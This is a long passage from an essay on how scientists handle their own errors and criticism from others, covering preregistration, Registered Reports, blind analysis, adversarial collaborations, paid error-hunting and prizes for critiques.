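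Scientists who imagined one of their own findings failing expected their reputation to score 2.87 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst. Scientists gave other people in that position 2.24. They rated researchers who admitted being wrong better than those who did not (2.09 against 2.38), but scientists who imagined their own finding failing expected an admission to make almost no difference.

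Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists exaggerate the damage, but they compared what people think others would do with what people say they would do themselves. Most of us expect to be fairer than our colleagues, and scientists also describe themselves as more faithful to the norms of science than their peers. Some of the gap could therefore come from people overrating their own fairness, and real colleagues might be harsher than 2.24. We also learn little from the experiment about volunteering an error that nobody else has noticed, because in every scenario the replication had already failed in public.

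Charles Ebersole, Jordan Axt and Brian Nosek (2016) surveyed thousands of American adults and smaller groups of students and researchers. Respondents' opinions of a scientist depended more on how the scientist pursued knowledge and responded to a replication than on whether the original result was true. They preferred a scientist with boring but certain results to one with exciting but uncertain results, but the researchers among them believed the exciting scientist would get more rewards. If they are right, an author can gain respect by admitting an error and still lose a job to someone with a more exciting record.

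### Are those who confess a selected group?

These findings may overstate the benefit of self-reporting, because authors choose whether to report their errors, and those who do may have less to lose. Lu and colleagues suggest that self-reported errors may be more innocent or easier to explain. Suppose that authors lose no citations for minor errors and 12 per cent of their citations for serious ones, whoever reports them. If 10 per cent of self-reported errors are serious, compared with 70 per cent of the rest, the average losses will be 1.2 and 8.4 per cent, and self-reporting will seem to protect authors even though it has no effect.

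People who admit errors may also have had safer careers to begin with. The statistician Andrew Gelman has published four corrections to his own papers, two of them for errors serious enough that he could have retracted the papers. Gelman (2018) reported that his career was "still going ok", but he was already a prominent professor at Columbia. Frances Arnold drew widespread praise in 2020 for retracting a paper on enzymes and apologizing, a little over a year after she won a Nobel Prize. A postdoctoral researcher who has published three papers and finds that one is wrong cannot conclude much from either case.

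Some selection works in the other direction. Authors may admit an error because they expect a critic to expose it soon, and they might lose more citations than someone who volunteered a well-hidden mistake.

Researchers cannot randomly assign authors to confess, but they could compare errors of the same kind and severity made by authors at the same career stage. Until someone does, the evidence supports only the conclusion that authors who report an honest mistake do not usually suffer the penalty that follows when others expose misconduct. It doesn't show that an author with a serious and embarrassing error would be better off confessing.

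### Criticizing other people's work

The probability q depends on critics, who have even less to gain. A critic spends weeks on someone else's paper, and readers get most of the benefit. *The Division of Replication Labor (2022)* argues that in fields with replication problems, nobody has the explicit job of confirming results or gets rewarded for it. A few recent schemes pay people to find errors, but most critics work unpaid in their spare time.

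Critics may also have trouble getting published. Tom Hardwicke and colleagues (2022) examined the policies of 330 top-ranked journals in 22 disciplines and found that 63 per cent accepted criticism of papers they had published. Those journals often set limits, typically 1,000 words and 12 weeks after publication. The lowest word limit was 175, and the shortest deadline was two weeks. A critic who needs to obtain the data and repeat the analysis will often miss such a deadline.

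Hardwicke and colleagues then took a random sample of 2,066 articles from journals that did accept criticism. Only 39 of them, or 1.9 per cent, had attracted any. The critiques drew 44 replies from authors, and in 41 the authors said their conclusions had not changed. Some of the critics must have been wrong, so the 41 replies don't measure stubbornness, but it is hard to believe that so few of the criticisms had any force.

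In 2016 the nutrition and obesity researcher David Allison and several colleagues reported that they had tried to get errors corrected in more than 25 papers but had given up because it took too much time. Some editors took months to respond, and some journals wanted to charge the critics for publishing the correction.

Gelman thinks editors ration criticism because a paper in a good journal also serves as a credential in hiring and promotion. A critique usually contains less work than original research, so publishing many of them would weaken the credential. He suggests giving critiques and replications a separately labelled section, so that they appear beside the original papers without counting as equivalent. Jeff Leek, another statistician, was less worried. He pointed to the rising number of retractions and argued that a research system has to tolerate a lot of failure to discover anything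 interesting. Gelman agreed that journals should publish speculative work, but wanted it to be easier to point out which speculations had failed. He admitted that critics like him relied mostly on anecdotes to judge how much shaky research gets published.

Critics who go ahead anyway may make enemies. One reader replied to Gelman that because critiques are rare, people ask why a critic has picked on one team and not another. In her doctoral dissertation, Zoé Ziani questioned a well-known study by Francesca Gino, then a professor at Harvard Business School. Ziani says two members of her committee refused to approve the dissertation until she removed the criticism. In 2023 Joseph Simmons, Uri Simonsohn and Leif Nelson, who write a blog on research methods, published evidence that someone had tampered with data in four of Gino's papers. Gino, who denies misconduct, sued them and Harvard for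 $25 million. A judge dismissed the claims against the bloggers about a year later. Such lawsuits are rare and usually concern alleged fraud rather than honest error. Nobody has good figures on quieter kinds of retaliation, such as a hostile review or a lukewarm reference.

### The dispute over tone

Because journals published so little criticism, much of it moved to blogs and social media, and psychologists began to argue about how critics should behave there. In 2014 Simone Schnall complained of bullying after other researchers failed to replicate her study of cleanliness and moral judgment and one of them mocked the result on his blog. She also thought the replication had a statistical flaw and objected that the journal had not let her review it. Daniel Kahneman proposed an etiquette under which replicators would consult the original authors in detail before starting.

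The argument became much angrier in September 2016, when a draft column by Susan Fiske, a former president of the Association for Psychological Science, began to circulate online. Fiske accused some critics of "methodological terrorism", a phrase she dropped from the published version. She accepted criticism in journals, where editors and reviewers can check it and keep it civil, but argued that self-appointed critics on social media attacked people's character and motives as well as their work. She said that some of their targets had left the field and that students were deciding not to enter it.

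Gelman replied that critics used blogs because journals had turned them away. He thought Fiske was defending a system in which established researchers controlled what was published and who could object to it. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni argued that psychology's tone was not worth worrying about compared with its unreliable findings, and that complaints about rudeness let authors avoid answering the criticisms.

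Neither side had much systematic evidence. Fiske did not identify the people who had left, and psychologists leave universities for many reasons. Her opponents could not easily show that politer criticism would have failed, although Hardwicke's figures support their complaint about journals. Researchers' views also seem to depend on whose work is targeted. Fetterman and Sassenberg found that scientists supported the movement for more replication slightly less after imagining that it had singled out their own work.

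The calculation partly supports both sides. Harsh public criticism raises L, the loss from exposure, and so gives authors a reason to check their work before they publish. But if critics are equally harsh on people who concede, they also raise D and give authors a reason to stay silent or keep defending their work. Complaints about tone can discourage personal abuse but also legitimate criticism, which lowers q.

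Dana Carney and Amy Cuddy were the two best-known researchers behind the power-pose study. Carney drew wide praise for disowning the finding. Cuddy continued to defend a version of it, endured years of criticism, some of it abusive, and left her tenure-track post at Harvard in 2017. Carney's concession may explain part of the difference, but Cuddy was also far more famous for the idea, and her TED talk had made her a much bigger target.

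## Do tests fixed in advance make researchers harder on their own claims?

Dana Carney's team could report the statistical test that gave a p-value of .05 rather than the one that gave .052 because it had not committed to either in advance. Some researchers now commit to their tests before they see their results, so they give up many of the ways to rescue a failing claim while they still expect it to succeed.

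### Committing to a plan

Researchers preregister a study by posting a date-stamped record of their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses online before they collect the data. This makes p-hacking easier to spot. It also makes researchers less able to find a pattern in the data and then claim to have predicted it, which psychologists call HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"). But nobody has to approve the plan or check that the researchers kept to it, and they can still leave a disappointing result unpublished.

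A Registered Report is stricter, because a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to accept the paper before anyone knows the results. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, describe the process:

| Step | Escape it closes |
|---|---|
| Authors submit their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analyses, and reviewers ask for changes | Choosing an analysis after seeing which one works |
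| The journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result | Hiding a negative result, or rejecting a paper because of one |
| Authors register the approved plan and carry out the study | Quietly changing the plan |
| The data must pass quality checks that the authors chose in advance | Finding technical faults only when the result is unwelcome |
| Authors label any extra analyses as exploratory | Presenting a lucky find as a prediction |
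| Reviewers check that the authors followed the plan and that the conclusions fit the results | Judging the method by the result |

In a drug trial, for example, the quality check might be a blood test to confirm that participants took the drug. If they did, the authors cannot blame a failed prediction on people who skipped their pills. Authors may still change the plan, but *Practical routes to preregistration* says the changes must be minor and approved by the editor. Readers could not always check whether authors had followed these rules, because in 2018 only half of the 70 journals that had permanently adopted the format required authors to make the approved plan public. Chambers and Tzavella later put the share at 87 per cent of 213 journals.

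The promise to publish also changes an author's incentives. In the earlier invented example, checking a claim before publication benefited the author only if outsiders exposed more than 44 per cent of wrong claims. If a failed result earns as much credit as a successful one, the threshold drops to 11 per cent, because the author risks only the effort of checking. Hiring committees may still prefer positive results, and reviewing the plan typically delays the research by several months.

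### Do fewer claims survive?

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. Authors found support for their first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the Registered Reports.

This gap may have causes other than the format making researchers more self-critical. Chambers and Tzavella suggest that authors may save risky hypotheses for a format that guarantees publication, or that the format attracts people who were already careful. Another possible cause is that many Registered Reports are replications of doubtful findings, though excluding replications raises the figure only to about 50 per cent.

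Risky hypotheses could explain the 44 per cent but not the 96 per cent. Suppose that a share h of all hypotheses is true, and that a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. Honest authors would then find support for 0.8h + 0.05(1 − h) of their hypotheses, which is 44 per cent if about half of the hypotheses are true and only 80 per cent if all are. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, make the same point about sports science. To reach 96 per cent honestly, psychologists would have to be right nearly every time and run much larger studies than they usually do. Generous scoring, such as counting partial support as support, may account for some of the excess.

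Few of the journals in that comparison published both kinds of paper, so the journals' other policies might have affected the results. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, therefore matched each of 170 Registered Reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period. Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, did something similar in sport science, but could find only ten Registered Reports. Wiseman and colleagues, in *Registered reports*, examined a parapsychology journal that had published an early version of the format from 1976 to 1992.

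Other researchers have studied preregistration without a journal's promise to publish. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 that were not preregistered. Bennett and colleagues examined about 2,000 sports science articles from 2024, and *Study preregistration* examined a registry for parapsychology. Support is counted differently in each row below, so the figures are best compared within a row.

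| Study | Commitment | Supported, with commitment | Supported, ordinary papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues, psychology | Registered Report | 44% | 96% |
| O'Mahony, mostly psychology and health | Registered Report | 46% | 78% |
| Tsai and colleagues, sport science | Registered Report | 54% | 79% |
| Wiseman and colleagues, parapsychology | Registered Report | 8% | 28% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues, psychology | Preregistration | 69% | 68% |
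| Bennett and colleagues, sports science | Preregistration | 46% | 57% |
| *Study preregistration*, parapsychology | Preregistration | 16% | 47% |

Parapsychology is useful here because it rules out the explanation that researchers keep their safer hypotheses for ordinary papers. If telepathy and clairvoyance do not exist, every hypothesis that they do is equally false. Yet ordinary papers in the field reported significant results more than three times as often as Registered Reports did. The 8 per cent rate in the Registered Reports is statistically compatible with the 5 per cent that chance alone would produce.

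Preregistration alone made no visible difference in psychology and a modest one in sports science. The exception is the parapsychology registry, but researchers had posted their results there, so publication bias could not hide the negative ones. This suggests that much of the gap for Registered Reports comes from negative results being published, and less from authors looking harder for flaws. Registered Reports also add outside review of the plan and an editor who enforces it, and nobody has separated these effects. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports*, a review presented in June 2026, still found limited evidence on the format's effects in psychology.

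The preregistered studies that van den Akker and colleagues examined had about 960 participants on average, compared with 537 in those that weren't preregistered. A larger sample makes a failed prediction more informative, even if authors are no more willing to report one.

### Plans that authors do not follow

Preregistration can hardly restrain researchers who ignore their plans. Van den Akker and colleagues compared 300 preregistrations with the resulting papers and found discrepancies, often unacknowledged, in how researchers measured variables and collected and analysed data. In sports science, 134 of the preregistered papers stated a hypothesis, but for 93 of them the registered plan contained a different hypothesis or none.

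Peter Clayson and his team checked whether studies of the brain's electrical activity, including Registered Reports, had followed their plans. Only 15 of 92 published papers had done so completely, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. Clayson thinks most of these researchers were short of time and didn't bother to report small changes they expected to be harmless. Many changes are sensible, since equipment breaks and participants drop out, but readers can judge a change only if they know about it. Clayson's own paper, itself a Registered Report, lists its departures from the plan. Bennett and colleagues list theirs too, and report that one of their predictions failed. They had expected at least 15 per cent of sports science papers to be preregistered, but found that 10 per cent were.

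### The retraction of a paper about rigour

In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) described how four laboratories developed 16 new findings with large samples and preregistered tests, then tried to replicate one another's findings. They succeeded in 86 per cent of attempts, compared with about half in earlier projects, and credited their rigorous methods. The team included several well-known reformers of psychology, among them Brian Nosek of the Center for Open Science, which runs a registry that many psychologists use, and Leif Nelson, one of the three bloggers whom Francesca Gino sued.

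Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer then checked the project's own plans. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, they objected that the team had originally set out to study a different question, whether an effect shrinks merely because scientists investigate it. The project's paper said that its analyses of replicability were preregistered, but they were not. As the student magazine Spiegeloog explains, readers therefore could not tell whether the main claim was a result of HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). The project could have produced a striking paper either way, since shrinking effects would have been startling and stable ones were reassuring.

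The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the paper in September 2024, as Jessica Hullman (2024) recounts in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. The retraction notice, which *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) quotes, lists "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data" among the concerns. All the authors agreed to the retraction because they had wrongly described the overall analysis as preregistered, but they disputed the other concerns. The journal invited them to submit a new manuscript.

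The retraction is weak evidence against the methods, because the 16 findings had preregistered tests and the notice contained no accusation that anyone invented data. It is stronger evidence that experts in these rules can still break them, even in a paper about the rules. The public plans were still useful, because they gave two critics outside the project the information they needed to challenge it.

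### Hiding the answer from the people who calculate it

A fixed plan works best when researchers can foresee what might go wrong. Particle physicists, who spend much of their time studying errors in their own equipment, often cannot. Many instead use blind analysis, in which they hide the result from themselves until they have finished adjusting the analysis.

Suppose a team measures how long free neutrons survive before they decay, and earlier experiments gave 880 seconds. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The team's raw result is 884.8 seconds, with an uncertainty of 1.5. The equipment has two undiscovered faults. Correcting one would lower the result by 3.0 seconds, and correcting the other would raise it by 2.5.

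A team that can see its result corrects the first fault and gets 881.8. This is close enough to the accepted value of 880 that the team stops looking and publishes. A blinded team has a computer add a secret number to the result, in this case 7.3, so it sees 892.1. Correcting the first fault changes this to 889.1, but the team can't tell whether its actual result has moved closer to 880, so it has no reason to stop. It completes its checks, finds the second fault and gets 891.6. It subtracts the 7.3 only after the checks are done, and gets 884.3, which differs from the accepted value by nearly three times the uncertainty. The team has agreed beforehand to publish whatever result it gets.

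Blind analysis makes researchers judge each correction without knowing whether they will like its effect. It could have helped Richard Lucas, who looked for reasons to exclude participants only because his results had disappointed him. Chambers and Tzavella recommend it for Registered Reports whose authors cannot specify every step beforehand.

### A planted signal

Physicists at LIGO, the American observatory that searches for gravitational waves, tested their whole collaboration by allowing a few members to secretly shake the detectors' mirrors to imitate a passing wave. The others knew this might happen, but not whether or when it would.

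On 16 September 2010 the detectors recorded a fake signal that only a few people knew about. It looked like two very dense objects, such as a black hole and a neutron star, spiralling into each other. LIGO's physicists and their European partners at the Virgo detector spent six months examining it. To find out how often noise alone could produce such a match, they shifted the data from one detector by several seconds relative to another. A real wave could then no longer appear in both at once, so any remaining matches had to be accidental. They calculated that noise would produce a signal like this less than once in 7,000 years. The few who knew it was fake told the others only after a paper was ready to submit, in March 2011.

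The collaboration had done worse in 2007, when it noticed a planted signal but was not confident enough to claim a detection. Knowing that a signal might be fake also gave everyone a reason to keep checking and to avoid leaking the news. But the right response to the 2010 signal was to believe it, while suspecting that it might be planted. The exercise therefore tested whether physicists could recognize the kind of signal they expected, much more than whether they would reject a convincing error.

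### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In 2011, physicists at OPERA, an experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, got a convincing but wrong result. They timed neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, over the 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva. The neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have, with an uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds.

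The team had analysed its data blind, deliberately using out-of-date timing corrections that made the neutrinos look 1,048.5 nanoseconds early. It switched to the proper corrections only at the end, which removed 987.8 nanoseconds of that. This kept the physicists from steering towards the answer they expected, but it could not reveal a fault in the timing equipment.

After months of further checks, the team announced the result in September 2011. It asked other physicists to scrutinize the measurement and declined to speculate about what it meant. Some members thought the announcement was premature and kept their names off the paper.

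Physicists responded with many papers, most of them theoretical. Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that neutrinos travelling so fast should have lost much of their energy on the way, and measurements at ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment, showed no such loss. This was a strong reason to suspect a mistake, but it did not show where the mistake was. CERN then sent shorter pulses, which made each neutrino's departure time clearer. Twenty neutrinos arrived about 62 nanoseconds early, so the team had not simply misjudged the neutrinos' departure times.

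OPERA's own physicists found the fault that winter. An optical cable that carried the time signal from a GPS receiver was not fully plugged in, which made the neutrinos look about 73 nanoseconds early. A clock that ran slightly fast had offset about 15 nanoseconds of that error. Correcting both reduces the neutrinos' apparent lead from 60.7 nanoseconds to about 3 (60.7 − 73 + 15), well within the uncertainty. The physicists also compared their records with those of another detector in the same laboratory, using particles from cosmic rays that had passed through both, and found that OPERA's timing had been off by about 73 nanoseconds since 2008.

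The team announced the problems in February 2012, and new measurements agreed with the speed of light. In March its spokesman, Antonio Ereditato, and its physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, resigned after a divided vote of no confidence. Their request for scrutiny had helped establish that something was wrong, but only people with access to the equipment could check the cable. Their critics thought they should have checked it before going public.

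### Careful tests of poor questions

These routines can make a test more trustworthy without making it worth doing. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* notes that a preregistered prediction is a harder test when it is more specific. Almost any improvement, however small, would support "exercise improves mood", but "exercise raises the mood score by two to four points" would be wrong if the change were smaller or larger than that. O'Mahony found that Registered Reports stated their hypotheses no more clearly than other papers did. Only about 8 per cent of either kind of paper set competing hypotheses against each other, as rivals do when they design a study together in an adversarial collaboration.

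Reviewers of a Registered Report can reject a proposal because its research question is poor. The *Registered Reports Guidelines* ask them to consider the question's importance and whether the hypotheses are plausible. But reviewers usually share the assumptions of their field. In *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, Haeffel (2022) argues that psychology's findings might not produce cumulative knowledge even if all of them could be replicated, because psychologists pursue publishable results more than they pursue problems.

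A plan can also contain the flaw that ruins the study. If Palmer had preregistered his search for stomach bacteria, his plan would probably have specified the same unsuitable stain. Reviewers who trusted the stain would have approved the plan, and he would have followed it exactly and found no bacteria.

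## Does it help to invite or pay others to attack a claim?

Because an author and reviewers can overlook the same flaw, some researchers bring in critics who have a reason to find it, such as rivalry, a fee or a prize. They have tried four main arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the critics | What critics may see | What critics gain | What the author must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial collaboration | The rivals choose each other | Everything in the joint study | Authorship, and a chance to prove a rival wrong | Publish the results jointly |
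| Red team for a study | Organizers, from volunteers | Manuscript, materials, data and code | A fee | Respond to each report |
| Paid error-hunting | The programme's organizers | Published paper, data and code | A fee, plus more for bigger errors | Answer questions and act on recommendations |
| Critique track or contest | Critics choose themselves | Usually only what is public | A publication or a prize | Nothing |

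### Rivals who design the test together

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) used an adversarial collaboration to study a mistake psychologists call the conjunction effect. For example, many people think that Linda, a fictional woman who is outspoken and cares about social justice, is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

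Daniel Kahneman thought that people judge Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller because she resembles a feminist. Ralph Hertwig thought that this error would disappear if researchers asked how many women like Linda are bank tellers, instead of asking for a probability. He also thought that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as bank tellers plus feminists, as in "friends and colleagues". He suggested two clearer wordings, "and are" and "who are", and expected both to remove the effect, while Kahneman expected only "who are" to do so.

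Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter. When the list of questions included other descriptions as filler, the effect appeared with every wording, so both men had been wrong about "who are". Without the filler, the effect disappeared with Hertwig's wordings. The two men interpreted these results differently and published both interpretations.

They also recommended a procedure for other rivals. Its main steps are:

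1. The rivals agree on a first study and, if they are far apart, on an arbiter.
2. Each rival says what result would change their mind, at least partly, and how they would interpret an unwelcome one. The arbiter records the answers.
3. Everyone accepts beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side may then propose another experiment.
4. The arbiter controls the data, and may publish with one rival if the other stops cooperating.
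5. All of them sign the paper. If they still disagree, each adds a separate discussion of limited length.

The second step makes it harder to explain away a bad result, because a rival who does so may have to contradict their own earlier statement.

The three had presented the method as new, but in an *Erratum* (2001) they acknowledged that Edwin Locke had told them it was not. In the 1980s Locke had worked with Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who disagreed about whether people work harder towards goals they helped to set. Their joint experiments traced much of the disagreement to how each team had assigned goals. Latham's experimenters had explained the goal and encouraged people to accept it, while Erez's had announced it curtly. Neither team could easily have learned this from the other's published papers.

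Twenty years later, another team repeated part of the Linda study with 1,032 people. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* reports that the effect appeared for Linda and that ambiguous wording did not explain it, which favours Kahneman. The effect did not appear for a second fictional person, James, so it may depend on how the person is described.

### Two theories of consciousness

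Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) used the method on a much larger scale in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the help of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. Its supporters expect the basis of conscious vision to lie mainly at the back of the brain.

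Supporters of both theories worked with a neutral group called the Cogitate consortium. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the design and the competing predictions before the team reported any results. The neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data, so neither side could adjust the analysis in its own favour.

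The 256 participants looked at faces, objects and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The consortium recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and electrodes implanted in epilepsy patients. It used separate participants for each technique and made the data public, for example in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*.

| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Result |
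|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers detect what the person saw? | Prefrontal cortex should contain this information | The back of the brain should be enough | Prefrontal cortex contained only some of it |
| What happens while the picture stays on screen? | A prefrontal burst when it appears and another when it vanishes | Activity at the back for as long as the picture lasts | Lasting activity at the back, but generally no second prefrontal burst |
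| Which areas synchronize? | Prefrontal and visual areas, briefly | Visual areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Frontal and visual areas did, but there was no lasting synchrony at the back |

Each theory therefore got something right and failed an important test. Supporters of integrated information theory emphasized that two of their three predictions had held. They thought the electrodes might have been too sparse to detect the missing synchrony. Supporters of the workspace theory suggested that participants might not have consciously registered a picture's disappearance, since the task did not require it.

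*Beyond Cortical Signatures* rejects one possible defence of the workspace theory, that the equipment was too insensitive to detect the second burst. The same prefrontal sites responded strongly when pictures appeared, and other areas responded when the pictures vanished. Participants may not have noticed the disappearance, but in that case the experiment was a poor test of the prediction. The theory's supporters had helped design the experiment and could have raised this problem beforehand.

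The consortium did not declare a winner. It borrowed Lakatos's later view that scientists may keep the core of a theory after a failed prediction and revise the assumptions around it, as long as the revisions lead to successful new predictions. This approach is reasonable for theories with many parts, but it gives supporters a lot of freedom to defend a theory after its predictions fail. The dispute also spread beyond the participants. After news reports in 2023 presented integrated information theory as the winner, 124 researchers called the theory pseudoscience in an open letter and argued that the experiment had not tested its central claims.

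### Did the rivals change their minds?

None of the leading supporters gave up their theory, but some agreed to further tests. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes new experiments on monkeys and mice. Its co-authors include Giulio Tononi, who proposed integrated information theory, and Lionel Naccache, a leading workspace theorist.

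Kahneman said in a 2022 lecture that, roughly speaking, people do not change their minds about anything that matters, but a year later he publicly changed his own about income and happiness. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton had reported that happiness rises with income only up to a point and then levels off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it keeps rising. With Mellers as arbiter again, Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data and found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people. In their joint paper, they explain why Kahneman and Deaton had overstated the levelling-off and why Killingsworth had missed it.

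That dispute was easier to settle than one about theories of consciousness. It concerned the shape of one curve, suitable data already existed, and each man could admit a mistake and still be partly right. Supporters of a theory of consciousness may have spent decades on it, and they can give up one prediction while keeping most of the theory.

Undecided researchers can still use an adversarial collaboration to learn which predictions failed, without relying on an experiment that only one side chose. But they may have to wait years for the results, as with the Cogitate project, whose final paper appeared seven years after the theorists first met to plan it.

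### Hiring a red team

Few authors have a rival who will spend years on a joint study, but critics can be hired for a shorter review. *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* (Lakens and Tiokhin, 2020) describes a 2020 trial in which Nicholas Coles and three co-authors let organizers hire critics to examine a paper they were about to submit. From 22 volunteers, the organizers randomly chose one critic for each of five areas of expertise. The critics had three weeks and access to all the materials, data and code. Each received $200, and the organizers gave money to charity for every important error the critics found.

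The critics submitted 107 reports. A neutral arbiter, the psychologist Ruben Arslan, read them and the authors' responses and counted 18 distinct issues that mattered. Five were major:

- two unknown limitations of a key experimental manipulation
- a poorly designed and described calculation of the sample size needed
- a wrongly reported statistical test in the supplement
- missing information about the participants

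Fees and donations came to $1,660, or about $330 for each major error. Coles and his co-authors postponed submission and began a new study to address some of the problems.

The authors had been ready to submit the paper, so the critics clearly found problems they had missed. But the organizers did not also send it to ordinary reviewers, who might have found some of these problems without pay. Lakens and Tiokhin themselves conclude only that a red team is feasible.

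The critics could be useful even if they agreed with the paper's conclusion. Sincere dissenters may be better than appointed ones at getting a group to consider other ideas, but noticing a wrong statistical test mainly requires skill, time and the data. The organizers also did not offer co-authorship, which would have given critics a reason to hold back objections that could prevent publication.

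The red team arrived after data collection had begun. Several of the flaws were in the design and would have been easy to fix before then. Reviewers of Registered Reports assess the plan at that earlier stage, but they have no finished data or code to check.

### Bounties for errors

Arslan had already offered rewards to anyone who found errors in his own papers. In his *Bug Bounty Program*, they range from a beer for a typo to €400 for a coding error that changes a paper's main conclusion. He wrote on a Max Planck Institute for Human Development blog that he had done all he could alone to make fewer mistakes, and that his work probably still contained undiscovered errors.

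In February 2024 Arslan, Malte Elson and Ian Hussey launched a larger scheme called ERROR at the University of Bern, with 250,000 Swiss francs for four years. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports that it pays reviewers up to 1,000 francs to check a highly cited psychology paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that depends on how big the errors they find are. Authors get 250 francs for providing data and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. According to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page, the organizers choose the papers and reviewers and judge how serious the errors are. Authors must agree to take part and promise to take appropriate action where the programme recommends it.

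The first review was friendly. The neuroscientist Jan Wessel says in The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* that he went to college with Elson and that they discussed which of Wessel's papers to use. Wessel wanted one he had written alone, so that a bad result would not hurt a former student who was still looking for a permanent job. Russell Poldrack checked a tenth of the studies in the paper's literature review and found wrongly copied values, some overlooked papers and a coding mistake in one figure, none of which affected the results.

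Wessel then had his trainees recheck all the studies. They found more mistakes but also made some of their own. He calculated a 52 per cent chance that he and a trainee had made the same error somewhere and never caught it. The journal's editor decided the errors did not need a correction, so readers of the original paper may never learn of them.

ERROR planned to review about 100 papers. It had published four complete reviews by July 2025, according to Elson's *The ERROR project* (2025). At that pace it would finish about 11 by January 2028, though it may speed up because other reviews were under way. *ERЯOR*, a 2026 talk abstract by Elson, Hussey and colleagues, still listed the ratio of benefits to costs and the prevalence of errors among the things they aimed to estimate.

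One of the four papers had a major error. It had concluded that police killed disproportionately many Black people in parts of the United States where White residents had stronger implicit racial biases, and that only those residents' biases mattered once the analysis adjusted for demographic differences. According to the paper's error report, a re-examination of the underlying assumptions found this unsupported. Four papers are too few to show how common such errors are. Even if they had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 81 per cent.

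The reviewed papers were not a random sample, because most authors never took part. By August 2024 ERROR had selected 134 papers, but authors had agreed to a review for only 17 of them. Most of the other authors did not answer. Some had lost their data, and some said the law prevented them from sharing it.

Reviewers were also hard to find. Those with the right technical skills are often doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, who risk offending senior colleagues, and a fee does not remove that risk.

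### A place to publish refutations

Critics of machine-learning papers can publish objections on a blog, but doing so does little for their careers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that machine-learning conferences open a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where reviewers would judge critiques of earlier papers and the conference would publish the good ones. A hiring committee could then count a refutation as a publication. As of late 2026, no major conference appears to have opened such a track.

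Schaeffer and colleagues included a sample critique of a paper on min-p, a method for choosing the next word when a language model writes. ICLR, a leading conference, had selected the paper for an oral presentation in 2025, which few papers receive. The critics reanalysed the paper's data and argued that it left out some of the human ratings and tested the rest incorrectly. They concluded that min-p was no better than older methods. This shows that critics with access to a prominent paper's data can find serious problems in it, although they chose this example themselves.

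Even with a dedicated track for critiques, critics might pick easy or unpopular targets, and someone would have to judge whether each critique is correct. The criticized researchers know the work best but have an interest in the outcome. Organizers could invite them to reply without letting them decide whether to accept the critique.

Critics can also start their own journal. Why Evolution Is True's *Peer Review* (2026) describes a new one that critiques articles from other journals. In a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, Kevin McCaffree and a colleague complained that career incentives, "moral fads" and groupthink can turn peer review into a way to certify "fashionable nonsense". People with a grievance are likely to choose their targets from one side, so a collection of their critiques doesn't show how bad a field is. They may still be right about a particular paper, and readers can check a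 specific critique whatever the critic's motives.

### Prizes for criticizing a movement

In 2022, organizers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of its ideas and institutions. Anyone could enter, and the judges looked for criticism that was important, constructive and aware of earlier arguments. The organizers received 341 entries and gave about $120,000 to 31 of them.

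The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the rules favoured critics who accepted most of the movement's assumptions. Scott Alexander, another blogger, argued that institutions are comfortable with sweeping attacks on their outlook because nobody has to do anything about them. He thought people find it much harder to accept that a particular person or decision was wrong.

One of the top prizes went to a health economist's detailed review of how the charity evaluator GiveWell calculates the cost-effectiveness of charities. The review made specific claims that GiveWell could have found embarrassing, so it meets Alexander's standard. But Mowshowitz's objection still applies, because the economist accepted that donors should compare charities by such calculations, which is one of the assumptions Mowshowitz thought the contest protected.

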